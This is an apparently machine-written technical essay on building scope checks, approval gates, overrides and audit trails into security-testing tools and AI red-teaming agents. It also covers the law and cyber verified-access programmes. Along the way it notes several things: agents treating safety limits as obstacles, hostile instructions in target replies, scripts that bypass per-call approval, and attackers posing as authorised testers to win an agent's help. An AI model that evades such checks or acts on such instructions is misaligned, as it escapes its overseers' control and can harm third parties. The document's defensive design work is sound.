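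Even in Protected mode, ZAP may contact sites outside the scope. Some of its features open a real browser, which loads scripts and other files from wherever the page requests them. Browning (2025), in *Scope context not being enforced*, excluded addresses and chose a strict scope check, but other sites still appeared in the report. Bennetts replied that most applications do not work unless the browser can fetch everything. Wes (2021), in *How to prevent scanner from accessing out of scope items?*, described similar behaviour in Burp Suite, a commercial web-testing tool, which contacted Facebook and Google during a scan of one site. ZAP's developers say that it does not attack these other sites, and loading a public script is harmless in most tests. Because the scope limits only attacks, a client who also needs to limit which sites ZAP contacts will need a firewall.

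### Selecting and blocking techniques by label

A scope can also restrict techniques, and the risk labels described earlier make this practical. In Nmap, an operator can select scripts with a logical expression. The option `--script "not intrusive"` is a loose filter because it allows unlabelled scripts and ones that send data to third parties. The expression `"safe and not external"` is stricter because it excludes any script without the `safe` label. Adding `default and` to the front would narrow the selection to scripts in the default set.

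Before scanning, the operator can use `--script-help` with the same expression to list the matching scripts with their categories and descriptions (Nmap). But the expression only applies to the command in which the operator types it. To enforce it, an employer would have to let operators run Nmap only through a program that adds the expression to every scan and rejects attempts to change it.

Nuclei, a scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery, excludes some techniques unless the operator asks for them. Each technique is a template, a short file that describes what to send and what to look for in the reply. ProjectDiscovery's *nuclei-ignore* lists four excluded tags: `dos`, `local`, `fuzz` and `bruteforce`. It also names 13 templates that the developers excluded because they may report flaws that do not exist. The list therefore mixes dangerous techniques with inaccurate ones, so an operator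 cannot assume that a skipped template is risky.

An operator can bring back an excluded tag with `-include-tags` or a single template with `-include-templates`. According to ProjectDiscovery's *How to Run Nuclei*, the scan stops if the exclusion list exists but Nuclei cannot read it. If the file is missing, Nuclei prints a warning and continues without those exclusions. Continuing is the wrong behavior for a safety limit, because deleting the list is at least as easy as damaging it, and nobody will see the warning during an overnight scan.

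An employer can add exclusions to Nuclei's system-wide settings file, but the operator's own settings take priority. If they include an exclusion list, it replaces the employer's list instead of adding to it, and an empty list clears it. If Nuclei cannot parse one of these settings files, it warns the operator and ignores all of them, so a typing error in the operator's file could remove the employer's exclusions. These settings are useful defaults, but an employer who needs a firm limit would have to set it elsewhere.

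Metasploit has a different kind of limit, based on the state of the target. Many modules include a check for the flaw they exploit, and a developer can add a feature called AutoCheck that runs this check first. The result determines whether the module continues (Metasploit).

| Result of the check | Meaning | Does the module run? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The check used the flaw and obtained evidence | Yes |
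| Appears | Indirect evidence, such as a version number, suggests the flaw | Yes |
| Detected | The service is there, but the check cannot tell whether it has the flaw | Yes |
| Safe | The check did not trigger the flaw or did not find the service | No |
| Unknown | The check could not get enough information | No |
| Unsupported | The module has no check | No |

Metasploit's *Msf::Exploit::Remote::AutoCheck* code turns AutoCheck on by default in modules where a developer has added it. Blocking on "Unknown" is cautious, but allowing "Detected" is less so, since the module may then attack a version it does not suit, which can crash the service. AutoCheck does not check whether the user has permission to attack the server. A stranger's vulnerable server passes, and the check itself sends traffic to that server, so any comparison with the scope has to happen before the check runs.

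The operator can turn AutoCheck off or set ForceExploit, which runs the check but ignores the result. Legitimate testers sometimes need this because checks can be wrong. In April 2026, Rapid7 (2026) fixed a bug in one module's check that appeared when the check ran against targets without the vulnerability.

Faults in a label also affect any limit that relies on it. Metasploit Pro, the commercial edition, lets an operator set a minimum rank for automatic attacks. Rapid7 describes exploits ranked Great or Excellent as unlikely to crash the target. Like its 2012 advice, this description goes further than the definition of Great.

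### When an agent chooses the technique

All these limits depend on someone selecting a technique and seeing its name. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent that selects the technique itself, after the operator gives it a goal in ordinary language. It picks from more than 45 attack strategies, sets the parameters, and writes and runs a Python script. The operator can then ask it to "try a different attack" without restating the target or the goal. The operator can inspect the script, but the agent runs it without waiting for a review.

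This is convenient for operators who do not know the techniques, but they are also the people least able to spot a dangerous choice. Each technique should therefore carry its ratings as fixed values that a program can act on, such as CRASH_OS_RESTARTS. The program only has to look for the value in a list, whereas a sentence in a module's description, such as the warning about EternalBlue's crashes, is useful to a person but hard for a program to apply reliably.

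The check should run in a separate program that the agent cannot edit, and all of the agent's traffic to the target should pass through that program. Giving the agent the labels and asking it to respect them is not enough, because the target's replies may contain hostile instructions and the agent may come to treat a limit as an obstacle to its goal. An agent that writes its own scripts can also bypass any check in the usual command by calling the testing library directly.

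AISI's framework Inspect has a suitable mechanism. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with particular inputs. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains how a developer can send each call to one or more approvers. An approver may be a person, an automatic rule or a custom program, and it can return one of five decisions:

- **Approve:** the call goes ahead.
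- **Modify:** the call goes ahead with different inputs.
- **Reject:** the call does not run, and the model learns why.
- **Escalate:** the next approver decides.
- **Terminate:** the current test ends.

A policy for a testing tool could be very short. The names here are invented, apart from Inspect's own `human` approver.

```
approvers:
  - name: redtest/scope_check
    tools: run_technique
  - name: human
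    tools: run_technique
```

The first approver would compare the technique and target with the scope. It would approve clear cases, reject forbidden ones and escalate doubtful ones to a person. The policy does not mention any other tool, and once a policy is active, Inspect rejects calls that no approver covers. If a developer forgets to include a tool in the policy, the agent therefore cannot use it.

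A rule for a plain tool name also matches longer names that begin the same way, so a rule for `bash` also covers `bash_session`. A policy set for a whole evaluation replaces the one the task's author attached to the task, so whoever launches the evaluation can loosen the author's limits. If an outside service runs the tools, Inspect cannot check the calls, so it raises an error instead of letting them through.

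The most serious gap concerns scripts. In the "code mode" of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the model requests approval only to run a script. The approval policy does not cover the calls that the script then makes to tools on the host computer, so approving the script allows whatever is in it. The agent in the 2026 paper also works through scripts, so it would need the same caution. A better design would make the agent request each technique by name, or would check each connection as the script makes it.

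Text filters are a poor way to enforce limits. In Meridian Labs' example for Petri, an AI agent that audits other models, an approver rejects any message containing "password" or "SSN". The example shows how to connect an approver, but as a safety rule it would block many legitimate security tests and miss the same request worded differently.

An automatic approver should also be bound by the limits around it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls its reviewer for Codex "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer can answer requests that would otherwise go to a person, but turning it on does not open the network or give the agent new folders to write in. A testing tool should work the same way, so that a mistaken approval can do no more harm than the outer limits allow.

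### A check before each run

The pseudocode below combines these ideas and assumes that someone entitled to grant permission has digitally signed the scope file. Anyone can use the signer's public key to confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed, so a tester can read the scope but cannot add a target without being detected.

```
function run_test(request):
    scope = load_scope()
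    if the signature is missing or invalid:
        refuse("scope is unsigned or altered")

    problem = find_problem(scope, request.target, request.technique)
    if problem: refuse(problem)

    plan = dry_run(request)           # sends nothing to the target
    for each step in plan:
        problem = find_problem(scope, step.target, step.technique)
        if problem: refuse(problem)

    start the test
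    before each new request that it sends:
        problem = find_problem(scope, next.target, next.technique)
        if problem: stop the test and report(problem)

function find_problem(scope, target, technique):
    addresses = look_up(target.host)
    if target.host is in scope.excluded:      return "target excluded"
    if target.host is not in scope.allowed:   return "target not in scope"
    if addresses is empty:                    return "target not found"
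    if any address is not in scope.addresses: return "address not in scope"
    if now is outside scope.dates:            return "outside agreed dates"
    for risk in (hazard, misuse, disclosure):
        rating = ratings[technique][risk]
        if rating is missing or "unknown":    return "technique not rated"
        if rating is above scope.maximum[risk]: return "risk above limit"
    return nothing
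```

Exclusions come first because broad permissions often have exceptions. ProjectDiscovery's scanning service follows the same rule. *Scan Exclusions* calls a list of permitted targets "allowlist mode" and gives an example in which the service leaves out a server that matches both the permitted list and an excluded group (ProjectDiscovery). The check does not consider finding severity, because severity is no reason to block a test.

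The dry run lists what the test would do without contacting the target. Existing tools already supply parts of this. Nmap can list its targets and scripts, and Nuclei's `-tl` option prints the templates a scan would use. A dry run cannot be complete if the test changes as it runs. For example, some Nmap scripts can add machines they discover to the scan when the operator sets the `newtargets` option, and an AI agent chooses its next step after reading the last reply. The pseudocode therefore repeats the check during the test.

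Suppose a client has authorised a test of shop.example.com at the address 192.0.2.10 from Monday to Friday. The tester starts on Tuesday, within the authorised scope. The shop's checkout page then returns a redirect, an instruction to continue at pay.example.net, which belongs to a payment company that has not authorised any testing. If the software checked only the original target and follows redirects automatically, it sends its next test request to the payment company. Repeating the check prevents this, because the software finds that the new host name is not in the scope and stops before sending anything there.

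A changed address is harder to notice because the name stays the same. Computers find a site by looking up its name in the Domain Name System, a directory that returns a numerical address. On Wednesday the client moves the shop to another hosting company, and the name now leads to 198.51.100.7. The new machine may be shared with other businesses, and its owner may forbid testing. Keeping to the old address is no safer, because the first hosting company may have given it to another customer. So the software should look up the name again, connect only to an address it has just checked, and stop if that address is not in the signed scope.

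This will annoy testers whose clients use large cloud services, where addresses change often. For those targets, the client could sign a scope that lists only names and accept the extra risk, or list the provider's whole range of addresses. Stopping a test that sends thousands of requests may also leave the target in an awkward state, so developers should let a technique finish cleaning up on targets that are still in scope. The software should treat the date the same way, because a scan that starts at 11.50 on Friday night would otherwise continue into Saturday without permission.

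The check covers only what the testing software sends. Whitehorn, in *Twelve Days of ZAPmas*, gives the example of a tester who enters attack text into a form on a site, which then passes the text to an outside service. Whitehorn prefers to keep traffic to other sites visible for this reason. But if the site's own server forwards the text, the tester's software may not detect it. The hidden-instructions test has the same problem, because the assistant is in scope but the people it can email are not. Only a precaution on the target's side, such as the copy with invented mailboxes, prevents that.

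### Overrides

Limits will sometimes be wrong, and testers who cannot override them are more likely to disable the whole mechanism. If the tool allows overrides, how much protection remains depends on how the override is designed.

An override should name the one limit it lifts. Metasploit's ForceExploit does this fairly well, because it ignores the result of the vulnerability check and is not described as doing anything else. Nuclei's `-include-templates` is narrower than `-include-tags`, which re-enables every technique with a given tag, even though the tester may need only one. Turning on ZAP's Standard mode is broader still, because it lifts the restriction for every site and operation, even if the tester only wanted to resend one request.

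Standard mode also doesn't expire. ZAP keeps the chosen mode between sessions, so a tester who leaves Protected mode for an unusual job in March may still be working without it in June, on a different client's system. An override should expire after one run or at a stated time, whichever comes first. If the tester needs the override every day, someone should correct the rule it bypasses.

The software should also ask for a reason, though it cannot judge whether the reason is good. Testers in a hurry will type "test" or "needed". A reference to the client's request is more useful, because a colleague can look it up. Reasons also help the developers. If ten testers override the same check because it fails on a common version of a program, the check needs fixing. An override that meets these conditions might look like this:

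```
lifts:      hazard limit, from low to moderate
technique:  load-test
target:     assistant-copy
expires:    after one run, or at 18:00 on 4 March
reason:     client wants peak-load results (request 2291)
```

Some limits should be impossible for the tester to override in the software. A tester may reasonably decide that a vulnerability check is mistaken, or accept a moderate hazard on a disposable copy, but cannot authorise a new target, because only the target's owner can give that permission. Adding a target requires a newly signed scope, even if the tester has to wait for it.

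An AI agent should not be able to grant itself any override, since it can write a convincing reason for almost anything. It can request one, and a separate program can hold the request for a person to review. TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approval* describes a commercial version, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks the call until someone approves it. The approver sees who made the request, the inputs and how long the approval would be valid. Meanwhile, the agent receives a technically successful reply telling it to wait. In a security test, a careless script might record that reply as a completed test that found nothing. To prevent this, the testing software has to read the gateway's "pending" label and report the technique as not run.

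## Usage guidance and proof of permission

If only the target's owner can authorise a test, the software's publisher also has to explain to operators how to get permission and decide how much proof of it to require. Some publishers do neither and print a legal notice instead.

### Instructions, terms and disclaimers

Publishers write usage text to instruct well-intentioned operators, set terms of use, or protect themselves from liability. One notice can serve all three purposes, but text written to protect a publisher rarely answers a tester's questions.

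sqlmap, the tool that finds database injection flaws, prints a notice at the start of every run, which Kali Linux reproduces. It states that attacking targets "without prior mutual consent is illegal", that users are responsible for obeying the law, and that the developers accept no liability for misuse or damage. The next line gives the start time, and the run begins.

Miroslav Stampar, one of the developers, proposed the notice in May 2011 because of "latest headlines". He wanted to remind users that they were adults and responsible for what they did. His draft used the phrase "mutual consistency". Chris O. (2011), in *Legal disclaimer*, suggested "mutual consent" instead, and doubted that anyone would hold the developers responsible with or without the notice. The developers now also quote it in sqlmap's *Frequently Asked Questions* to answer angry owners of attacked websites.

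sqlmap's notice mainly protects the publisher. It gives beginners little guidance, because they learn that consent is necessary but not who can give it or in what form. It also isn't really a term of use. sqlmap's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, doesn't restrict running the program, so an operator who ignores the notice may break the law while still complying with the licence.

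The notice in OpenAI's *Red teaming* on its managed red-teaming product mostly sets terms. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. They also need written permission from OpenAI, rather than from the code's owner, before they use the product to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code. This second rule is stricter than the law usually is, since people can generally study open-source code on their own computers. OpenAI can enforce both rules because it runs the service.

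The notice contains no disclaimer of liability. It gives a little instruction, since customers can check whether they meet the "own or expressly authorised" condition, but it does not explain how to obtain authorisation. On the same page, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source framework, for people who want to do their own red teaming. The managed product's terms do not cover their use of Promptfoo.

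Publishers would do better to put liability text in the licence and terms at sign-up, so that the screen where an operator sets up a test can be kept for instructions.

### What a tester needs to know

A good source for those instructions is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. It includes a template for rules of engagement, a signed document that sets out what testers may do. The signatures matter because testers often need to do things that the organisation's own policies forbid, such as breaking into a server.

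At a minimum, the leader of the test team and a senior manager of the organisation should sign the permission. If part of the system is on another company's network, or on a machine that several organisations share, those other parties usually have to consent in writing too. This rule would have exposed Scott Moulton's problem in Georgia, where he scanned a county web server that a competing firm owned. It is harder to establish who must consent for AI products, because one company may offer an assistant, a second may supply the model and a third may host it. A signature from the first does not necessarily cover the others.

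The document should list the permitted systems by address, as well as the systems that testers must leave alone. It should describe permitted and prohibited activities in enough detail to avoid ambiguity. For example, if testers may crack passwords, it should state how they will obtain the passwords. It should also give the testing hours and the addresses the tests will come from, so that administrators can tell a test from a real attack. Any departure from the rules needs permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them.

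When a test causes damage, NIST recommends stopping until the organisation has dealt with the incident and approved a restart. Often only the tests on the affected systems have to stop. The testers and the organisation should agree beforehand what counts as an incident, whom to call, who can restart the work, and what to do if they find a real intruder.

The guide is less specific about personal data. It warns that captured traffic may include employees' personal details or data that belongs to someone else, and leaves the requirements to the legal department. Testers then need rules for storing, sending and deleting whatever they collect.

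NIST's 2008 guide treats test results as sensitive because they would show an attacker where the weaknesses are. The guide has no advice on harmful model outputs, but the same reasoning applies to them. A jailbreak transcript may also contain dangerous instructions, so the tester should stop as soon as the failure is clear. Two sentences of a forbidden answer may prove that the model will comply, and continuing only produces more sensitive material to protect.

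Testers should know whom to notify about a weakness before they find one. NIST wants them to report critical weaknesses immediately to a named person. Whether they may tell outsiders depends on their agreement. For example, participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which invites people to attack the company's models, may reveal that they took part, but they need express permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already resolved.

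### A one-page example

NIST suggests that testers carry a one- or two-page summary as well as the full plan. Here is an invented example for the company whose AI assistant can read and send staff email.

```
RULES FOR TESTING THE STAFF ASSISTANT, 1-5 MARCH

Three parties have agreed to this test: the head of information security, for the company; the leader of the test team; and the firm that hosts the model, in a letter dated 22 February. A line manager's approval is not enough. The test covers assistant-copy, with the invented mailboxes. It excludes assistant-live, payroll, every real mailbox and anything else that this page does not name. The testers may use memorisation, jailbreak and hidden-instruction techniques, but they may run load tests only if the company asks in writing. They may test between 09:00 and 18:00, from address 192.0.2.44.

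Testers must stop and ring the duty officer (ext. 4100, deputy 4101) if a message reaches a real person, a service slows down or fails for anyone else, they reach a system that this page does not name, or they see signs of a real intruder. They must not repair anything by hand before calling. Only the head of information security can restart the test.

Personal      Stop after the first example. Record the prompt and
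data          the kind of data, not the data itself. Tell the
              privacy officer the same day.
Harmful       Stop once the failure is clear. Do not run code or
answers       follow instructions from an answer. Leave it in the
              restricted results store. Do not paste it into
              email, chat or another AI model.
Serious       Tell the duty officer at once. Tell nobody outside
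flaws         the company without its written consent.
Afterwards    Hand over the results and delete your own copies
              by 19 March.
Not sure?     Ask before you test.
```

The top half of this page and the stopping rules follow NIST's template closely, but the advice on harmful answers is new. The rule on personal data is needed even though the mailboxes are invented, because the copy of the assistant learned from the same internal records as the live one and may repeat them. Anyone who deploys an AI agent to run the tests still needs this page.

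### The law, and what a disclaimer can change

The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers testing tools as well as break-ins. Section 3A, in the official text of *Computer misuse offences*, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone use it for one of the Act's main offences, which include unauthorised access and deliberate damage. It is also a crime to supply a program believing it "likely" to be used for such an offence, or to obtain one in order to commit such an offence. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

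The word "likely" worries people who publish dual-use tools. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* raises the question of whether a well-meaning person commits an offence if many criminals download a tool from their website. While the law was going through Parliament, the Home Office suggested that "likely" meant a 50% test, but this doesn't fully settle what the word means. If 100 of a tool's 1,000 users are criminals, the publisher can be almost certain that somebody will misuse the tool, although the chance for any one copy is only 10%.

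Under guidance described in a January 2008 report by the Computer Crime Research Center, prosecutors should consider what a program does and whom its creator expected to use it, including whether it went only to a closed and vetted list of people. The Crown Prosecution Service also reminds them that some programs are dual-use. CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argues that only a change in the law would reassure researchers.

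Permission to test is a separate matter from the tool used. Section 1 of the Act prohibits unauthorised access, and campaigners object that it does so whatever the motive. CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* contrasts this with the United States, where the Justice Department has since 2022 told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. This charging policy gives researchers no right to test and does not stop companies from suing them. Britain may now move in the same direction. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports that the government's plan of 9 December promises researchers a legal defence, although the government has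 not yet published the bill.

The section 1 offence requires that the intruder knew the access was unauthorised, so a disclaimer about consent makes it harder for an operator who has just read it to plead ignorance. The disclaimer is also some evidence of what the publisher intended. If the publisher and customer have a contract, it may help to decide who pays for damage.

A usage warning cannot create permission, because the target's owner never agreed to it. It also doesn't change what the publisher actually believed, so someone who advertises a tool on a criminal forum gains little from adding "for authorised use only".

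### Four kinds of evidence

An unverified claim of permission is weak evidence that a user has it, as a case Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows. Attackers, whom the company judged to be state-sponsored, used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. They persuaded the model to help partly by posing as staff of a security firm carrying out defensive tests, a claim that was easy to make and that the model could not check.

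The table compares four kinds of evidence a publisher might ask for. The last column is a deduction about how each would have affected those attackers.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Effect on the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | The operator saw a condition and accepted it | Whether the operator told the truth | None, since they were already lying about this |
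| Signed scope document | Named people agreed to tests of named targets | Whether the signatures are genuine and the signers had authority | Strong if someone checks with the target's owner, weak if a plausible document is enough |
| Verified identity | Which person or firm holds the account | Whether this target's owner agreed | Moderate: they would have needed a stolen identity or a front company |
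| Verified control of the target | The operator can change something on the target | Whether the operator has authority to permit a test | Strong at first, weaker once they had broken in |

Control of a website is easy to verify. The software issues a random code, the operator publishes it on the site or in the site's Domain Name System records, and the software checks for it. A tester who does not control the client's servers can ask the client to publish the code. Control of an AI model is harder to verify, because a key to a hosted model proves only that its holder has an account. A company that runs its own assistant could set it to return the code in reply to an agreed question.

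None of the four is sufficient alone. An administrator may control a server but lack the authority to let anyone attack it, and a firm with excellent credentials may still enter the wrong company's address. The signed scope comes closest to showing the owner's consent, which is what matters legally, but only if the software can confirm who signed it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The largest AI companies have mostly chosen to verify users' identities. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask the company's models for help with security work.

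By 7 May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests. In one, the user wants a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. In the other, the user wants to run that demonstration against a named live site.

| Level in May 2026 | Intended for | Write the demonstration | Run it on a live site |
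|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Blocked, or replaced with safer checks | No example |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Written, with instructions | Declined, with an offer of checks that don't exploit the flaw |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | No example | Attack program written, then tried on a local copy |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and paired it with stronger verification and monitoring. The model was not supposed to be much more capable. OpenAI still blocked programme members' requests for actions such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems.

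The request to attack the live site contains no evidence of who owns the site. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the program anyway, and the user could presumably have run it against the site afterwards. OpenAI seems aware of this gap, since it wants more confidence about which systems people are targeting, and whether the work is authorised, before it widens access.

Verified accounts are a target for theft, so OpenAI also tightened its sign-in rules. From 1 June 2026, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which resists phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on system also resisted phishing. In August OpenAI announced that every individual member would need a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check uses a government ID and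 signals such as the health of the device to connect a real person to the account, while the key protects the account at each sign-in.

Individuals currently need a paid plan and at least one key whose credential nobody can copy to another device. A passkey on a phone does not count. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply, a month later than first announced. Members who turn the setting off can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI also found a technical fault in the identity check and removed access from the affected accounts.

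OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported at the time that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

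Blue did little to help with offensive work. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Red. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3%. OpenAI chose the kind of requests that Red is meant for, so the figures are little evidence of how useful Blue is for analysing malware. They also measure willingness to help, and greater willingness is only desirable if the identity checks work.

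OpenAI has since released newer models and has been slower to loosen their safeguards for Blue. By late November 2026, OpenAI's rules were as follows.

| Models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
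| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The looser safeguards are off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to give each user or project access, and someone then has to turn Daybreak on for the request. This design is sensible because a member's ordinary work keeps the usual safeguards.

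OpenAI still relies on the member's word that they have permission to test a target. It requires members to test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test, and it collects legal attestations. Linking these attestations to a verified identity is better than using either measure alone, because a member who lies can be identified and can lose their account. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

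### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's equivalent began with a single level of access. People could apply through an early form, *Cyber Use Case*, if the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
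| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This condition is close to NIST's and more precise than a general promise to act lawfully. But it is still a promise about future tests, and the terms do not require the company to submit each approval.

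Testing firms need a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. Their approval initially covers only their own systems. They must apply separately for client work, which is most of what such firms do. Anthropic also bans denial-of-service attacks in every tier, so a tester whose client wants an overload test will need another tool.

Higher tiers have stricter security conditions. Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant sign-in, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. Defense Access currently requires ordinary multi-factor authentication and access keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant sign-in too and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic retains members' data to look for misuse,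 but exempts some organisations.

Anthropic already requires customers who reach its models through a cloud provider to prove that they administer their cloud account by running a command or creating a special role in it. It could require a similar step to prove that customers control a target before they test it.

### Researchers whom verification excludes

Much security research comes from people who work alone, but neither company accepts individual applications for its red-team tier. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but a lone researcher can now apply only for Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on the newest models.

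Even the lower tiers burden applicants. An applicant to OpenAI must be an adult with a paid plan, a hardware key and acceptable identity documents, and must live in a region where the programme is available. Anthropic asks individuals for a paid plan and a government photo ID. For organisations, the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access among its considerations, and an applicant can't address these with better evidence of good character. The burden falls mainly on honest people, because attackers can use stolen accounts or run open models themselves.

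The companies have reasonable replies. Much defensive work needs no special access, and Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code or look for flaws in their own software. Its Defense Access program is explicitly open to bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and to maintainers of open-source projects. Smaller testing firms can also qualify for Red Team Access without a prestigious accreditation, but they need a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and recent evidence such as a redacted test report. Imperfect checks still make misuse slower and easier to trace, and the models in the higher tiers can do more damage, which justifies asking for more proof.

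These replies are convincing for people who defend systems, but less so for those who must prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, because they may need the exploit that the lower tiers restrict. The route for smaller firms requires two testers, so it does not help people who work alone. In May OpenAI expected access to widen as its checks improved, but individuals' access to the top tier has since narrowed. Neither company's terms include the number of applicants it turns away, so the size of the loss is unknown.

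A provider could admit more of them by asking for less evidence about the person and more about the target. Some owners already publish standing permission to test their systems. Anthropic, for example, generally presumes good faith under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* if researchers keep to its conditions. The provider could loosen its safeguards for an individual only while the software confines the work to targets with such a policy or to a disposable copy. This would suit flaws in one company's online service better than flaws in widely used software, where an exploit that works on the researcher's copy also works on everyone else's.

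## What the audit trail should record

A signed scope or approved override helps after an accident only if someone can connect it to what the software did. The audit trail should link the two, and the simplest way to choose its fields is to start from the questions people will ask later.

### Five questions

Suppose the company from the earlier example is testing a copy of its AI assistant. On Tuesday morning an administrator notices strange prompts, and at 10:15 the copy stops responding. A week later, dangerous instructions appear on a public forum in wording that resembles the assistant's.

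| Question | What the trail needs |
|---|---|
| Was this traffic ours? | The source and target of every request, its exact time, and any name the software sends with it |
| Who caused this outage? | The person, the technique, the settings and the number of simultaneous requests, with start and stop times |
| Was the test permitted? | A reference to the permission, the version of the scope in force, the result of each check, and any override |
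| Can anyone repeat the result? | The full prompt, the versions of the software and models, the settings, and the number of attempts |
| Did anyone take harmful output away? | An identifier for each output, and an entry each time someone opens, copies or exports it |

The software has to record failed attacks as well as successful ones, because a partial log can confirm that traffic came from a test but can't rule it out. It also helps if the software identifies itself to the target. The garak settings shown in NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* include a user agent, a short text that a program sends with its web requests, which names garak, its version and its website. An administrator who finds that text in a server log knows whom to ask. The text doesn't prove that garak sent the request, because the user agent is only a setting and anyone can send the same words.

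Repeating a result is harder with AI models than with ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce different answers. garak's *Reporting* gives the example of a jailbreak that works on one reply in five. A developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After five independent tries, the chance of seeing nothing is still 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The trail should record the failed attempts as well as the successful one, so that the developer knows to keep trying. Otherwise, the developer may conclude that the tester made a mistake.

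No trail can fully answer the last question, since a tester can photograph the screen. It can at least show who had the opportunity.

### PyRIT's records and labels

PyRIT keeps a good research record. According to Microsoft's *Memory Data Types*, it stores each part of a message as the operator or attacking model wrote it and as the target received it. With each part, it records the target, the attack, the time and any converters that changed it. It also stores each score with the scorer's reasons, and each attack's objective, number of turns and outcome. A researcher can search the database for every prompt that went through a particular converter, or for every score from a particular scorer.

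The audit trail should identify the target by more than its network address. *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, from the security company NCC Group, describes passing PyRIT's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can record them. Each turn of the conversation produced three requests, the first to the attacking model. The attacking model and the target ran on the same service, so their requests went to the same host, and the investigator had to look at the model's name to tell them apart. A trail that recorded only network addresses would make PyRIT seem to have attacked the target more often than it did.

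PyRIT is much weaker at recording who ran the test. It relies on labels, which Microsoft's *Memory Labels and Advanced Memory Queries* describes as free-form tags. Two labels, `operator` and `operation`, are standard. A tester can set labels for all prompts through the `GLOBAL_MEMORY_LABELS` environment variable, but labels passed in the code take precedence.

Suppose Priya sets her own name as the global operator, then runs a script she copied from Tom that still contains `operator: tom`. PyRIT attributes the attack to Tom. Here that happens by accident, but someone could do it deliberately to blame him. Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* explains that the labels do not change what PyRIT sends, so they don't help the target's owner either.

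The database has similar limits as evidence. By default, PyRIT writes to a file on the tester's own machine. A tester can choose a temporary database that disappears when the program exits, and a command-line option overrides whatever the team has configured (Microsoft). PyRIT also silently leaves out any message the code marks `not_in_memory`, according to Microsoft's reference for the storage functions. Other functions can change labels after they are recorded, or delete and recreate every table.

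Researchers need to be able to correct a mistyped label or throw away a trial run, but a database that allows this is weak evidence in a dispute.

PyRIT's browser interface is somewhat stricter. It requires both standard labels and opens a colleague's past attack as a read-only conversation. But operators can still edit the labels on the screen. A team that deploys the interface on Azure can require a Microsoft sign-in, and the audit trail should take the operator's name from that sign-in instead of an editable label.

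### Logs from garak and Inspect

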